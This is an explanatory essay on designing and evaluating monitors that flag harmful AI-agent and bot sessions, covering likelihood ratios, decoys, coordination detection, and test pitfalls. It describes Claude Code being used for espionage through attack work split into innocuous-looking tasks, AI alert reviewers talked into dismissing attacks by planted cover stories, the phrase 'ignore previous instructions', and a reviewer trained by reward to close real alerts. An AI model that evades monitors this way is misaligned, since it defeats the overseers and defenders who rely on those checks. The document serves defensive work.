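A thief who needs only one visit can skip creating an account without losing anything. One breach by ShinyHunters affiliates took only hours to go from first access to bulk data theft, and a monitor that waited for the intruder to create an account would have missed it. The monitor's builder should therefore start from each kind of harm and ask what an attacker needs to do to cause it, because a step that one attack requires may be optional in another.

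### Decoys

A decoy is something that looks valuable but has no legitimate use. One example is a password, stored in a file on a company server, for an account that no employee owns. Harmless agents have no reason to log in with it. An attacker often can't tell a good decoy from a real password without trying it, and avoiding every password that might be a decoy would mean avoiding real ones too.

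Sekoia, a security company, set up a decoy server running Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. An attacker stole the server's login details and tried to misuse its AI agent. This shows that decoys can attract people who attack AI systems, but a single decoy server isn't enough to estimate the false-positive rate on a working company network.

Suppose 10 per cent of attacks on the example service try a decoy login, compared with one in 100,000 harmless agent sessions. The likelihood ratio is 10,000. The decoy would catch 200 attacks a day with about two false alarms, a precision of 99 per cent, but it would miss the other 1,800 attacks.

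Harmless agents might set off a badly placed decoy. A coding agent that searches a whole folder for a setting will read every file in it, including one with a planted password. A monitor should therefore treat using the password as much stronger evidence than reading the file. Even using it does not prove there is an attacker, because an agent that lacks the password it needs for a task may try any it finds. Such an agent has probably exceeded its permission, but the right response may be to correct it rather than hunt for an intruder.

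### What happens afterwards

HUMAN Security argues that a shopping assistant and a fraud operation can behave identically. Even then, their results may differ. After a fraud, the cardholder may dispute the payment, or the account's owner may report being locked out. An attacker can't easily remove these signals, because they come from the loss that the fraud causes the victim.

The results of an agent's actions become known late, and some victims never notice a loss. Results are most useful for identifying harmful past sessions and linking new sessions to them, for example when an order goes to an address that has already received several disputed orders.

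A third Cequence case, at a large telecoms company, shows why a monitor should not judge an agent by its disguise. In September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on the company's sites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. They signed in, passed multi-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code sent to a phone), reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

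A browser update revealed the automated traffic, because the company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while this traffic went from almost none to around 98 per cent in about 48 hours. The speed suggests that one operator was updating a fleet of cloud browsers. The monitoring system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic remained under observation.

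The version jump showed who was probably behind the traffic, but not whether it was harmless. The successful logins and second checks are better evidence that it was, since a stranger with a stolen password would often fail the second check. But someone who had taken over an account might also put an expensive phone in the cart. A low rate of disputed orders over the following weeks would make it much safer to leave the agent alone.

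### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

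Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators' software split each attack into small tasks, such as looking for weaknesses, checking whether a password worked or extracting data, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

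Each task looked legitimate on its own, since a hired tester might ask for any of them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told VentureBeat, "Only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge." Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't say exactly what its monitor measured. Long activity alone would be a poor signal, because harmless coding agents also work for hours. An agent that scans a network, then collects its passwords, creates a hidden account and copies its databases is much more suspicious, unless the network's owner ordered the work.

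The campaign made thousands of requests at its peak, sustaining several operations a second. Anthropic treats this rate as proof that Claude was working autonomously and not just advising a person. It also notes that Claude read far more data than it wrote, as it would if it were analysing stolen files. Both observations are evidence of autonomy, but they don't show malice, because a harmless agent searching a company's logs for a fault can work as fast and also reads far more than it writes.

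Klein told VentureBeat that the patterns were very distinct from human behaviour, but that is also true of harmless agents.

Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" in its September 2026 report. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in the report. A monitor that ranked accounts by autonomy would have put the accounts behind those break-ins near the bottom.

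### How Anthropic found later cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic does not explain how it first found the hacking cases, but it gives some account of how it found the others.

Anthropic found seven of nine covert political influence operations through its own detection systems or investigations. It learned of the other two from tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and one from OpenAI, which had seen suspicious activity on its own platform. Anthropic found four of six weapons-related cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development.

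One of the biology cases began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often each method succeeds or how much it misses. But in at least two of them, someone outside the company noticed first.

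The cases also show why a monitor needs to connect sessions. A group in Yemen divided its work on a guided rocket across many sessions so that none revealed the full purpose. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller pieces. In a case of covert purchasing for Russian customers, each request for a price or a supplier's details looked mundane.

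### Adding up weak evidence

After adoption, the odds that an automated session on the example service is harmful are 1 to 104. The monitor can multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of each observation if the observations are independent, meaning that one makes another no more or less likely among harmful sessions or among harmless ones.

Suppose that each observation is 1.5 times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones. If the odds that a session is harmful start at 1 to 104, one such observation raises them only to about 1 to 69. Twelve raise the odds to just past even, and seventeen multiply the starting odds by about 985, to roughly 9.5 to 1. Seventeen weak signs can therefore justify an alert together even if none would alone.

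The monitor must also count observations that suggest an agent is harmless. Suppose that harmful agents try another route after 45 per cent of errors, and harmless agents after 30 per cent. Trying another route then has a likelihood ratio of 45 ÷ 30, or 1.5, and not trying one has a ratio of 55 ÷ 70, or about 0.79.

A monitor that only adds up suspicious events will eventually flag any agent that works long enough. For example, a harmless agent that runs into 57 errors will try another route after about 17 of them. A monitor that counted only those 17 would put the odds that the agent is harmful above 9 to 1. If it also counted the 40 errors after which the agent didn't try another route, the odds would be about 1 to 1,600.

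The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s when to stop collecting evidence of this kind. In his sequential test, the monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by the ratio of each new observation. It flags the agent if the score reaches an upper limit, clears it if the score falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching. The limits follow approximately from the error rates that the builder wants:

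upper limit = recall ÷ false-positive rate

lower limit = (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

For half its alerts to be correct, the second rule needs a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.77 per cent, which set the limits at about 104 and 0.2. With the error habits above, the test would need on average about 68 errors to decide about a harmful agent and 33 to decide about a harmless one. A test that always used a fixed number of errors would need just over 100 for the same recall and false-positive rate.

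Few sessions contain that many errors, so the monitor needs either stronger signals or evidence from several sessions. In the invented audit, three failed logins had a ratio of 30, which is stronger evidence than eight observations with a ratio of 1.5 each.

Wald's test also assumes that an agent is either harmful or harmless from start to finish. An agent may work harmlessly for hours before a malicious page hijacks it, and by then the monitor may have cleared it. One remedy is to never clear an agent and never let its score fall below 1, so that earlier good behaviour can't offset later harm. This catches a change sooner but raises more false alarms in long sessions, so the upper limit has to be higher.

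### When evidence does not add up

Seventeen observations may not be seventeen independent pieces of evidence. An agent that encounters one broken page may try seventeen other routes to the same information. If every agent that tries one route goes on to try all seventeen, the whole series has a ratio of 1.5, and the odds are only 1 to 69. If the seventeen attempts came from five separate faults, the odds would be about 1 to 14. In both cases, a monitor that multiplied all seventeen ratios would report odds of 9.5 to 1.

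Overlapping features cause the same double counting. The problem is worse with AI agents because the same model in the same software tends to repeat its behavior. A simple precaution is to count related events once, for example once per fault instead of once per attempt. The builder can also measure how often the whole series of events occurs in known harmful sessions and in known harmless ones, and use the ratio of those two rates directly.

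A feature whose ratio stays at 1 whatever else the monitor has seen, such as even click timing, adds nothing however often it occurs.

This also applies to the espionage campaign, whose individual tasks looked legitimate. Suppose that, among both harmful and harmless accounts, 10 per cent scan a network and 10 per cent extract a database. Each action alone then has a ratio of 1. But if harmful accounts that do one always do the other, while harmless accounts do the two independently, then 10 per cent of harmful accounts and 1 per cent of harmless ones do both. The combination has a ratio of 10, which a monitor can find only by measuring the two actions together.

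The evidence also has to come from the same actor. One of the hackers described in Anthropic's September 2026 report used stolen keys to Claude accounts and mixed the attack with the owners' traffic. A monitor that combined all the activity on such an account would count the hacker's actions as evidence against the owner.

### From single accounts to groups

More than a decade ago, researchers who study social-media bots found that judging each account separately had limits. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) recounts that early detectors relied on every bot having some trait that set it apart from real users. Bot makers responded by using stolen names and photos, gaining real followers, and mixing a few malicious posts with many harmless ones. In one experiment, social-media users recognised 91 per cent of older bots but 24 per cent of newer ones. Platforms removed 60 per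 cent of the older bots and 5 per cent of the newer ones.

From about 2012, several research teams began looking for coordination between accounts instead. This fits the principle of looking for signals that harm depends on, because one fake account has little influence and its owner needs many to act together.

*Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes a group of this kind from the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. A marketing firm working for one candidate ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. Each had a detailed profile and thousands of followers, and posted a few times a day, mostly quotations. But whenever the candidate posted, all of them retweeted the post within minutes.

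To find such groups, the researchers wrote each account's history as a string of letters, with one letter for each type of action, and compared the strings using methods from DNA analysis. Groups of bots shared patterns that groups of genuine users did not.

A single shared action, retweeting the candidate, was not enough to identify a bot. The researchers certified 991 accounts as bots, about half of all the accounts that had retweeted the candidate, so a rule that flagged every retweeter would have been right only about half the time. The speed and repetition of the retweets were more telling. Cresci and colleagues also cite earlier work based on the idea that a group that acts together once may be innocent, but one that reacts the same way every time probably is not.

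AI companies can also look for signs of coordination. On 11 September 2025, a network of supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. Anthropic recognised the pattern and traced about 70 such sites to a single account that used Claude to write their stories.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) applies group evidence to a different kind of abuse. Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looked benign, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same ability, looked suspicious. Anthropic competes with these companies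 and relies mainly on its own records, but its argument about volume is sound, because a company that needs millions of answers must still make the requests, even if it spreads them over more accounts.

### Harmless agents that share a platform

Agents from one platform can look like a coordinated attack even if their users have never met. They share a model, software and often network addresses, and they may all update at once, as the agents at the telecoms company did. When a popular phone goes on sale, thousands of them may open the same pages in the same order within minutes. Cresci lists highly coordinated groups of people who look automated as an unsolved problem in bot detection, and agents of one product are probably more alike than any group of people.

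Suppose again that an agent platform sends the example service 50,000 harmless sessions and 200 attacks a day. A monitor that flagged all of these sessions because they were similar would have a precision of 0.4 per cent. Requiring greater similarity would not help if the harmless agents resemble one another as closely as the harmful ones do.

Links between accounts can mislead in the same way. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for armed drones, but eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. A monitor that assumed every linked account was doing weapons work would have been wrong about those eight, which gave no reason for suspicion when judged individually. Services that resell access to AI models create a similar difficulty. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers'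 requests.

A monitor can reduce the risk by comparing agents with others on the same platform. The software and addresses they share then have a ratio of 1, so they don't affect the calculation. The monitor can look instead for links that the harm creates, such as several accounts that try usernames from the same stolen list, use the same stolen card or send goods to the same delivery address. These links still need checking, because the delivery address might be a parcel locker that hundreds of unrelated customers use. The monitor should count the address against an account only if orders sent there have an unusually high rate of disputed payments, and preferably only if the account also has suspicious activity of its own.

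## Measuring a monitor before relying on it

Evidence such as a shared delivery address can mislead a monitor on live traffic. A builder can find many such weaknesses beforehand with a careful test:

1. Collect harmless sessions, including sessions of current AI agents, and keep the benign look-alikes in a group of their own.
2. Train the monitor on older sessions and test it on newer ones.
3. Keep some whole types of attack out of training and use them only in the test.
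4. Choose the alert threshold before looking at the test data.
5. Recalculate precision at the base rate of the service where the monitor will run.
6. Report how many attacks the monitor finds within the reviewers' alert budget.

Most of these rules come from research on malware and intrusion detection. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list ten common mistakes and check 30 papers from leading conferences for them. Every paper contained at least three. In 90 per cent of the papers, at least some of the data did not represent the real problem, and in 73 per cent, the detector had information it would not have in real use.

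Newer research has these problems too. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 security papers that relied on language models. They found that every paper made at least one of nine mistakes, some old and some specific to language models.

### Harmless sessions that resemble attacks

A monitor will raise few false alarms in a test if the harmless sessions look nothing like attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for requests that misuse Google's Gemini model for hacking. They measured false alarms separately on ordinary coding requests and on harmless questions that security experts had picked because they resembled attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. One monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify each request, wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of the ordinary requests and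 14.1 per cent of the look-alikes.

A single false-positive rate for both groups would depend on how many look-alikes the test happened to include. The builder can instead measure the two rates separately and combine them in the proportions of live traffic:

false-positive rate = (1 − s) × rate on ordinary sessions + s × rate on look-alikes

Here s is the share of harmless sessions that are look-alikes. Suppose a monitor on the example service wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary agent sessions and 10 per cent of look-alikes, such as agents retrying a customer's half-remembered password. If one in 100 of the 208,000 harmless agent sessions is a look-alike, the monitor raises about 414 false alarms a day, about half of them from look-alikes. A forecast based on a test set without look-alikes would be 208 a day, and one based on a test set with half look-alikes would be about 10,500. The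 test set needs many look-alikes so that the builder can measure how often the monitor wrongly flags them, but the forecast has to use their real share of harmless sessions.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the same effect in measured data. With attacks making up 2 per cent of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when all were look-alikes.

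The harmless set should also include the agents that customers use now. The builder can run popular agents on normal tasks and ask some customers for permission to use their agents' sessions. Three of the four human-or-bot detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested classified about a third of agents as human, which a test set without agents would not have revealed.

Harmless and harmful sessions should, where possible, come from the same sources. Arp and colleagues trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. The detector's recall was 96 per cent, but fell to 85 per cent when both groups came from Google's store. The web address of Google's store had been one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. A monitor could likewise learn where sessions came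 from if all its harmless sessions came from the builder's laboratory and all its attacks from live traffic.

### Later sessions and unfamiliar attacks

Many tests split their data at random, so the monitor trains on some sessions that are newer than the ones it is tested on. This makes the test too easy, because attacks are often variants of one another. If an attacker ran the same script 1,000 times, a random split would put some of the runs in training and the rest in the test, and the monitor would only have to recognise a script it had already seen.

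Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much such choices matter, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They set three rules for a realistic test:

- Everything in the training data is older than everything in the test data.
- Harmful and harmless examples come from the same period. Otherwise, a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test matches its share in the real world, which they put at about 10 per cent.

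The table gives the F1 scores of one published detector in their experiments.

| Malware in training | Malware in test | Random split | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.32 |

With 90 per cent malware in both sets, the detector scored very well, and testing it on later apps barely changed its score. With a realistic 10 per cent in both sets, testing on later apps lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.32. A builder who corrected only the time order could therefore still get a very misleading score. Realistic testing also changed the ranking of the three detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, and this one fell from the best published score to last place.

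A language model used as a monitor may have seen the test data during its training. Evertz and colleagues found that adding a fifth of the test data to a model's training data raised its F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. Testing on sessions recorded after the model's training ended avoids this problem. The builder should also record the exact version of the model, since a provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it.

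Newer sessions may still contain only familiar kinds of attack. To find out how well the monitor detects unfamiliar kinds, the builder has to leave whole types out of training, such as all attacks on password resets, and test on those. Even a change in the input's form, such as its length, can make a monitor miss attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Gemini's internal activity as it read short prompts. The classifier missed 13.7 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99.1 per cent of attacks in very long ones.

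### Precision on a balanced test set

Suppose a builder tests a second rule for the example service on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless agent sessions. The rule flags 800 of the attacks and about eight of the harmless sessions, so its precision in the test is 99 per cent. Its recall is 80 per cent and its false-positive rate is about 0.77 per cent. At those rates, its precision on the service after adoption would be only 50 per cent.

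The test set is still useful because balanced groups measure recall and the false-positive rate efficiently. To find the monitor's precision in service, the builder then has to combine these two rates with the service's own base rate, using Bayes' rule. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) did this for a prompt-injection detector. The detector's precision was 89.3 per cent when one text in ten was an attack and 7.0 per cent when one in 1,000 was.

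Since the base rate is rarely known exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. The rule in this example would have a precision of 9 per cent with 200 attacks a day, 50 per cent with 2,000 and 67 per cent with 4,000.

AUROC, a popular score for detectors, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. It doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so a monitor can have a respectable AUROC even if most of its alerts are false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2 per cent of cases were attacks.

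### Recall within an alert budget

Recall within the alert budget fits the reviewers' work better. The tester sorts a day's alerts from the highest score to the lowest, goes down the list until the false alarms use up the budget, and calculates the share of attacks found by then. A monitor that finds 90 per cent of attacks with 5,000 false alarms a day may find almost none within a budget of 100 false alarms.

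This measure can also overstate a monitor's performance if the tester uses the test's answers to set the threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets thresholds this way for prompt-injection detectors and acknowledges that this favours them, because a working system must fix its threshold in advance. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide*, one detector's threshold was meant to give 80 per cent recall but gave only 68 per cent on the test data.

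### A simulated company with labelled look-alikes

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, applied most of these rules to a whole chain of monitors. Real companies rarely publish complete logs, so Canale simulated a company, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and its 35 kinds of log record about 415,000 events a day.

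The simulation includes 26 types of attack, such as a login from two distant cities within minutes, a hidden program on a laptop, and an employee copying a company's AI model. Canale wrote ten of them after tuning the detection rules on the other 16. The simulation also labels benign events that look like attacks, including emergency repairs, nightly backups and new software, so each false alarm has a known cause. The budget is ten false alarms a day.

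| Method | Attacks found with no budget | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, each checked against one event | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Departures from each user's or device's normal behaviour | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Combined risk scores | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Combined risk scores with those exceptions and links between systems | 71% | 19 | 71% |

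The fixed patterns found the most attacks and would have been useless to a team that could afford ten false alarms.

The combined scores add up weak evidence about each person, device or service. Each has a risk r between 0 and 1, and a new signal with weight w changes it as follows:

new risk = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each raise the risk from 0 to 0.75. Signals from rules that fire often count for less. In the version shown in the table, a signal's weight is its original score divided by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 therefore has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day and 0.07 if it fires 100 times.

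This weighting limits false alarms when harmless activity starts to set off a rule, but it also misses attacks whose detection depended on that rule. Canale simulated 300 new harmless programs appearing on the company's computers each day, so that the presence of a new program no longer helped to identify attacks. Recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70 to 5 per cent. Feature collapse caused by harmless agents would have much the same effect.

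If an intruder steals an employee's login, uses it to reach a server and then runs a strange command there, each system's log contains only part of the attack. Canale's monitor links the evidence by passing 40 per cent of a signal's weight to the people, devices and services connected with it. This raised recall within the budget from 0.62 to 0.81 on attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, but only from 0.63 to 0.66 on attacks within one layer.

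These figures depend partly on thresholds that Canale chose using the test's answers. When Canale instead set the thresholds on three simulated runs and tested them on seven others, the best methods kept almost all their recall, but each exceeded ten false positives a day in two to four of the seven runs. A larger company would also be harder to protect with the same number of reviewers. With ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic, one combined method's recall within the budget fell from 62 to 32 per cent.

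### An AI reviewer that dismisses attacks

Canale then had Google's Gemini models review the alerts before any person saw them. On its own, the monitor had found 39 of 73 attacks in one simulated run, with 32.7 false positives a day. The models removed about 90 per cent of the false positives, but Gemini 4 also dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks (31 per cent), and the smaller Flash-Lite model did so for 17 (44 per cent).

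Canale counted the attacks that had no open alert left after review, because an attack can raise several alerts and a person needs to see only one of them. Counting the alerts that the reviewers wrongly closed would therefore have been misleading. Counting only false alarms would also have been misleading, because both reviewers would have scored highly.

Attackers can also mislead such a reviewer. Canale let an AI attacker write text into fields that an intruder would control, such as a program's name, and retry after each failure. Plausible cover stories worked, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a tool for an urgent repair, but commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely did. Flash-Lite dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any such text, and the attacker got it to dismiss 56 per cent of the rest within eight attempts. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17 per cent within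 at most four attempts.

Training a reviewer on past alerts can make it worse at recognising new attacks. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns points for good decisions. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and closing a real attack cost 1. Sending an attack to a person earned half a point, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the average reward for each choice is:

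- closing it: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending it to a person: 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4, so a reward-maximising model would close an alert with a 35 per cent chance of being a real attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about attack types it had never seen. In six training runs, that figure rose to between 43 and 86 per cent. Canale suggests that the reward explains the increase but could not test this directly.

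### The complete system and real logs

In the complete system, fixed rules limit what the AI reviewer may decide. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to people. Gemini 4 may close other alerts only if it states at least 90 per cent confidence that they are harmless.

In three simulated runs, this system found 61 per cent of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, compared with 17.8 before Gemini 4's review. The monitor detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached people regardless of Gemini 4's decision. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25. In three new runs, the system found 57 per cent of attacks, and Gemini 4 dismissed four of the 23 that depended on its decision. The 25 cases in the first runs were too few to show that the review was safe.

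The system also performed far below its 61 per cent average on types of attack that Canale had not used to tune the rules. It detected only 17 per cent of attacks from the ten held-out types (14 of 81), compared with 88 per cent from the types used for tuning. A builder who tested only the familiar types would have expected to catch nearly nine in ten attacks.

The methods did poorly on real logs. Canale tried several of them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which testers acted as attackers. The only detection within the budget was a single alert that covered 19 of the 169 test attacks. On records of program activity from a DARPA exercise, linking evidence found all three labelled attacks but produced 109 false positives a day, and no method found any of them with ten or fewer. The login records came from a single kind of log, which left little to link,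 so the poor result doesn't refute the benefit of linking. But a company with similar records should not expect to match the simulated results.

Canale designed the company, the attacks, the look-alikes and the detectors, so the comparisons within the simulation deserve more trust than the percentages. Recall fell by 19 points when only the links between systems changed, so that change very probably caused the drop. The detectors' failures are also informative, because the simulated company's unusually complete logs should have made detection easier. But the percentages could be very different in a real company.

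The simulation also contains far more attacks than a real company of its size would face, about 49 a day in the runs with the complete system. If there were one attack a month and the other rates stayed the same, reviewers would see nearly 290 false alarms for each attack the system found. The listed look-alikes do not include AI agents, so the results can't show how well the system would perform if employees started using them. Canale has published the code, so other researchers could add agents to test this.

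### Estimating how many attacks a monitor misses

The tester knows about every attack in a simulation, but nobody does on a live service, so the builder has to estimate how many the monitor misses.

One way is to review a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a stricter second rule, which keeps to the example service's limit of 100 false alarms a day, raises 1,700 alerts a day, 1,600 of them real. Reviewers read 5,000 of the 208,300 automated sessions it did not flag and find ten attacks. The estimates are then:

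missed attacks = 10 ÷ 5,000 × 208,300 ≈ 417

recall = 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 417) ≈ 79 per cent

With only ten attacks in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be from about 68 to 89 per cent. Reading the 5,000 sessions at 12 an hour would take one analyst about 52 working days.

Small errors by reviewers can also distort the recall estimate. If they mistake one in 500 harmless sessions for an attack, they will report about 20 attacks instead of ten, and the estimated recall will fall to 66 per cent. A second person should therefore check every apparent attack. Reviewers may also overlook attacks, particularly those that look harmless within a single session, and this would make the estimate too high.

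The builder can also plant test cases by attacking the service from accounts set up for the purpose. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 planted attacks, its recall on attacks of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. Planting attacks takes much less work than searching for rare ones. Canale recommends running simulated attacks every night to notice when a monitor stops working. If reviewers don't know which alerts are tests, planted attacks also show how many real attacks they would dismiss.

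But planted attacks measure recall only on the attacks somebody thought of. Recall can differ greatly between attacks even when one person writes them all, as Canale's 88 and 17 per cent show. Someone who has not seen the monitor's rules should therefore design at least some of the tests.

Comparing a new monitor with an old one is misleading if the old monitor's alerts serve as the list of known attacks. Suppose the old monitor catches 1,200 of 2,000 daily attacks, and the new one catches 600 of those plus 600 of the 800 that the old one missed. Both have a true recall of 60 per cent. But if the test counts only attacks that the old monitor found, the old monitor scores 100 per cent and the new one 50 per cent. The new monitor's other 600 correct alerts would count as false alarms. Before the builder compares the monitors, reviewers need to examine the alerts that only one of them raised.

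Some sessions will remain doubtful even after review. Arp and colleagues advise against removing such cases from the test data, because a working monitor will have to judge them too. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only a few antivirus products flagged, about 13 per cent of the collection they drew on. This probably made their test somewhat easier than real use. A builder can report the results twice, once counting the doubtful sessions as harmful and once as harmless.

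### How little zero false alarms can prove

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested a detector for unapproved AI agents on Windows computers. It checks which online service a program contacts and whether the program also runs commands. Three of the nine harmless workloads in the test were "behavioural twins", scripts that acted exactly like the test agents but contacted ordinary services instead of AI models. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour flagged all three twins, while the new detector flagged none of the nine workloads.

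If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a result 5 per cent of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For nine cases this limit is about 28 per cent, so a detector that wrongly flagged more than a quarter of harmless workloads could still have passed this test. Canale and Soulis ran each workload five times, but the 45 runs are not 45 independent cases. They had also corrected the detector after an earlier version flagged one of the nine workloads. Excluding that workload raises the limit to 31 per cent.

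A builder would need 299 independent harmless sessions without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent. The example service's limit of 100 false alarms a day corresponds to a rate of 0.048 per cent, and showing that the monitor stays below that would take about 6,200 such sessions. The sessions should come from many customers and agent products, because thousands of runs of one agent may all behave alike.

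The detector also found all 12 test agents in most runs, but it scanned the computer within seconds of each agent starting. When Canale and Soulis scanned at random times for an agent that connected only occasionally, the detector found it in 15 of 40 scans.

This detector identifies agents whether or not they are harmful, so flagging a useful coding agent that the company has not approved counts as a correct detection. It could still help a company find out which agents its employees use. The builder of another monitor could then check what those agents do and add them to the test set.

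## Reviewing doubtful cases and choosing a response

Even a well-tested monitor will raise some alerts that reviewers can't resolve from the records. Elastic describes one such case, on a software developer's Mac in July 2026.

Elastic's security software began raising alerts about the laptop on 20 July, first about programs for private network connections and then about a script that fetched analytics data. On 22 July, alerts about programs started by AI tools jumped. The next day, Claude Code was running with a setting that reduced how often it had to ask for approval. Programs it had started sent a username and password through a public tunnel, a service that gives a program on a laptop a public web address without anyone opening the firewall. They also opened a second tunnel and installed software to keep the tunnels running after a restart.

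Two separate searches led Elastic's analysts to the laptop on 23 July. One started from a web domain with a bad reputation, the other from a group of related alerts. The analysts put the events in order and found that the whole sequence fitted two readings:

| What the records showed | If the developer was in charge | If an intruder was in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated checks of a login page until it responded | Testing whether an app had started | Malware checking in with its controller |
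| A login, then a download of spending and advertising figures | Looking at the developer's own dashboard | Stealing business data |
| Software that restarts the tunnels | Keeping the dashboard reachable from elsewhere | Keeping a way back in |
| Status messages in Russian | A Russian-speaking developer | A hint about the attacker's origin |

The domain's bad reputation did not establish whether the activity was malicious. Security companies flag the domains of free tunnel services because criminals use them, but developers use the same services to show their work to others. Elastic left open whether the activity was remote administration of a local dashboard or something more serious.

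Elastic advises analysts to keep alerts about severe outcomes prominent, and not to close them automatically because a trusted coding agent started the programs. A tunnel that exposes an internal app to the internet is dangerous whoever set it up. Sophos gives similar advice about rules that catch risky actions. Alerts that only record an AI tool starting another program should serve as background until a password, a tunnel or lasting access is involved. Claude Code triggered one such alert by reading its own login token from the Mac's password store, which is documented as normal behaviour.

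Elastic also recommends writing down both interpretations when the evidence supports both. This lets the next analyst see what would decide between them. In this case, the company could ask the developer, preferably by phone, since an intruder who controls the laptop could answer a chat message.

### When a response is worth its cost

The company doesn't have to know which reading is right before it acts. Suppose that a session is harmful with probability p, that a response would prevent a loss b if it is, and that the response would cost a harmless user c. On average, responding prevents a loss of p × b and causes a cost of (1 − p) × c. It is therefore worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or:

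p > c ÷ (b + c)

Expressed as odds, the threshold is c to b. The table applies it to the automated sessions on the example service, using invented costs and a loss of £500 per attack. These sessions start with odds of 1 to 104, or a probability of 0.95 per cent, and the last column shows how much more evidence is needed to justify each response.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Worth it above | Likelihood ratio needed |
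|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the session down | £0.50 | 0.1% | None |
| Ask for an extra identity check | £1 | 0.2% | None |
| Pause until a person approves | £10 | 2.0% | 2.1 |
| Block the session | £50 | 9.1% | 10 |
| Ban the account | £200 | 28.6% | 42 |

An alert can thus be useful even if it is usually wrong. A rule with a precision of 10 per cent would overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms, but it is precise enough to trigger an automatic block at these costs. A ratio of 104 would make half the alerts correct, but no response in the table requires a ratio that high.

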